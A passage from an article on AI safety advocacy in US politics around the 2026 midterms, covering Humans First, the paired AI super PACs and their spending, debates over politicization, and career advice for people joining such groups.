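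The two fullest accounts both come from interested parties. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, advises Innovation Council Action, a group that favors deregulation and has pledged to spend around $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Humans First could have avoided much of this by naming its founders and lender at launch.

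#### What the conservative label achieved

The new label did not win over the White House. "There is no one in this group that has any access," a source told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, replied that its members had supported Trump from the beginning and that the president would come to understand what his base wanted.

The label mattered less at a July protest against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which Humans First co-hosted. Some progressives, worried about the group's politics, had emailed the local organizer, Renee Spaziani. But more than 30 people came in heavy rain, both Democrats and Republicans, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Spaziani learned about Kremer's part in January 6 that day.

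Data centers can bring voters together, but they are an awkward subject for a group that wants Republican votes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Data centers may account for some of the wide gap in the NOTUS tally, which also counted views on infrastructure.

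In October Humans First published a platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). A group that included left-wing members could hardly have agreed on the visa restrictions.

### One organization, or many signatures

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a single organization for both parties. It welcomed the Trump administration's overhaul of the AI Safety Institute and promoted a Republican senator's chip bill, then ran advertisements against Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, over preemption. That record makes it hard to call the group an arm of either party.

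Leicht describes a drawback of holding such a broad alliance together. The advertisements ignored the safety rules in Trahan's draft and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Child-safety groups, unions and populists could all support that message, but most of them would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

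*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came from a looser arrangement. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, invited church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers to a meeting in New Orleans, according to an account on the Institute for Family Studies website. They produced five guidelines, including one against concentrating power. The organizations behind the declaration include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Neither has to share staff with the other or defend the other's views on abortion. But signing a statement of principles commits them to much less than lobbying for the same bill would.

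### The paired super PACs

The two biggest AI super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each have one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Fox News reported that Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean, an Illinois Democrat, and a six-figure sum on Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican. Public First also backed candidates from both parties in the March primaries, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Having two arms lets donors support candidates in both parties without asking Republican voters to trust an ad from a Democratic group.

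| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million in favor |
| Record soon after the New York primary | 25 of 28 candidates had won, one had lost, two were waiting | Every candidate but Bores had won, in 11 races |

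The spending figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and the win records come from CNBC. Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sledge found from election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About 42 percent of that, or $21.3 million, was spent for or against Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. (Stan's figures for that race add up to slightly more.) Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future spent more than $8 million without getting a nominee who opposed safety rules.

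The networks then largely avoided close races, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Sen. Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Democrats won nearly everywhere that night, so these defeats are weak evidence of which network had the better message.

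The win rates are also a poor guide. According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC reached 92 percent by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. It won all 74 races where its candidate was a favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. In an early count in White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), the crypto and AI industries lost nine of twelve competitive races, but most of the money came from crypto.

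### Advice on keeping AI safety out of party fights

Many people in AI safety circles think their movement should avoid every political dispute it doesn't need. It needs some politics because it wants governments to regulate companies and sign treaties, but they argue that each opinion it voices on housing, immigration or the Middle East drives away people who might have agreed about AI. They compare this to an astronomer who announces that an asteroid may hit Earth and then keeps posting about zoning reform, which will make people start to doubt the warning even if the astronomer is right about zoning.

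They also don't want the public to see the issue as belonging to any one group, so they favor statements signed by experts with different politics, messengers each side already trusts, and early access to research for both conservative and liberal journalists. Some would keep a neutral distance from the AI ethics field, which works on bias and discrimination, because many Republicans associate it with the left. They cite climate change as a warning. The appeal to save the planet was as universal as possible, but fossil fuel companies spent years presenting climate action as a left-wing cause, and activists who took up other left-wing causes made that easier.

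Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argue against AI safety keeping its distance from AI ethics. They say the feud between the two fields helps industry lobbyists, and that both should want outside audits, public tracking of AI incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability for harm. Separate organizations would make this advice easier to follow, because an ethics group and a conservative group can support the same audit rule for their own reasons without adopting each other's programs.

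Some on the left object that courting Republicans is itself a political choice. They fear that AI will first concentrate power in a few hands, so they see opposing powerful companies as part of AI safety. The usual reply is that Republicans hold the presidency until 2029 and can block federal legislation.

Another objection is that self-discipline won't make much difference, because once voters care enough about an issue, the parties will take sides on it whatever its advocates post online. If so, the better plan is to pass whatever laws are possible before then, though judging by the midterms, it may already be late for that. Even if a partisan fight is unavoidable, advocates can at least avoid making their opponents' work easier.

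Leicht thinks the main problem is too few groups with too little variety. Employees of AI companies will soon have a lot of money to give, and they disagree about almost everything, from nationalizing the companies to leaving the economy alone. If all that money goes through a handful of organizations with the same tactics, opponents will find them easy to attack, and politicians who care about safety but disagree on preemption will have no group to turn to. Leicht wants separate groups for security hawks, free-market conservatives, left-wing populists and others, even if they sometimes fight each other.

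The case for concentration is that a large, coherent effort can win. On this view, Democrats will write any AI law and can't pass it if unions and child-safety groups oppose it, so donors should back the coalition that includes those groups. Leicht replies that money helps most in getting a politician to care about the issue and much less in winning an election, as the Bores race showed. He also says that rival networks tend to spend in the same districts. His evidence for this is thin, because Fortune (2026) reported in June that the New York primary was the only race they had fought over.

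More groups will not help much if the same few donors control them all, because critics will treat them as one. Leicht acknowledges that experienced political operatives won't take tactical orders from AI safety funders. That independence would make a new group more credible, but donors may find it hard to accept.

### A speech for one audience

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor and a conservative, spoke at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, where Toscano also criticized the race with China. Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things his listeners valued: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He said little about extinction because many people find that danger too distant, and spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived.

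He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area companies. He also predicted that husbands would stop being breadwinners, families would live on welfare, and young people would prefer AI partners to human ones. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take jobs without sharing American values, and asked conservatives to protect the country's "digital borders." He wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. He reported getting good questions and a lot of interest from conservative media.

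A Democratic aide could agree with much of this. Democrats also worry about job losses and chatbots that replace relationships, and Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence too. But the aide would probably stop reading at the remark about immigrants "out-breeding our native populations," and would not want their boss to appear on a panel with the speaker.

Under the advice on avoiding politicization, advocates should give each side its own reasons and stay out of other disputes. These can conflict, as in Miller's speech, where immigration was both a reason his audience cared about and a separate dispute. A conservative speaker can decide the comparison is worth making, but a group open to both parties could not publish it without losing half its members. The group could use his point about tutors, perhaps as "Parents, not AI companies, should decide what values their children learn."

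Miller also told the audience that people who know more about AI think it is more likely to destroy humanity. When a skeptic later challenged this, Miller said he should have referred to knowledge of AI risks and AI safety. That claim is weaker because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks.

### What each structure means for a career

A researcher at a group open to both parties can meet aides on both sides, which helps with later jobs at think tanks or companies but less with jobs in Congress, where employers will ask which side the researcher worked with. For example, someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation who had promoted the Republican chip bill might have good references in Republican offices, while someone who had written the advertisements against Trahan might struggle to get an interview with her Democratic colleagues.

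A one-party group gives its staff a clearer record of party affiliation if the party accepts the group. Humans First's senior hires had already worked on Trump campaigns. A 24-year-old without that history could leave having worked for a group that some of Trump's allies consider left-wing and that Democrats associate with January 6.

Super PAC work is mostly partisan because staff usually work on one party's races, and much of the work ends with the election. The donors can also become a problem for staff later. Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI after working at Anthropic, so a Republican from Public First can expect questions about Anthropic, and a Democrat from Leading the Future about Andreessen.

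Small groups can also shut down. Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, once told supporters that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found new donors. Applicants should ask how many months of salaries a group has in the bank. At a group with two wings, they should also ask which wing would keep the name, money and debts if the group split.

The Bull Moose Project accuses effective altruist donors of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats keep control. An applicant can check any group for this problem, whichever party seems to be in charge:

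1. **One party makes the decisions.** Ask who approves the budget and the advertisements. If all the Republicans are outside lobbyists or spokespeople, or all the Democrats are, ask for an example of something they stopped.
2. **The group criticizes only one party.** Read its last ten press releases. A group that has never annoyed a Democrat probably has few Republicans with any influence, and the reverse is also true.
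3. **One party gets only token support.** For a super PAC, compare what each arm spent in competitive races. Small sums for safe incumbents cost little and prove little.
4. **The founders or main lenders are missing from the website.** Ask for their names before accepting the job. The software a group uses, such as Action Network, is much weaker evidence, because new managers often keep whatever their predecessors set up.
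5. **The two parties hear different accounts of the same bill.** Ask to see the handout for each side, and check that both mention the penalties.
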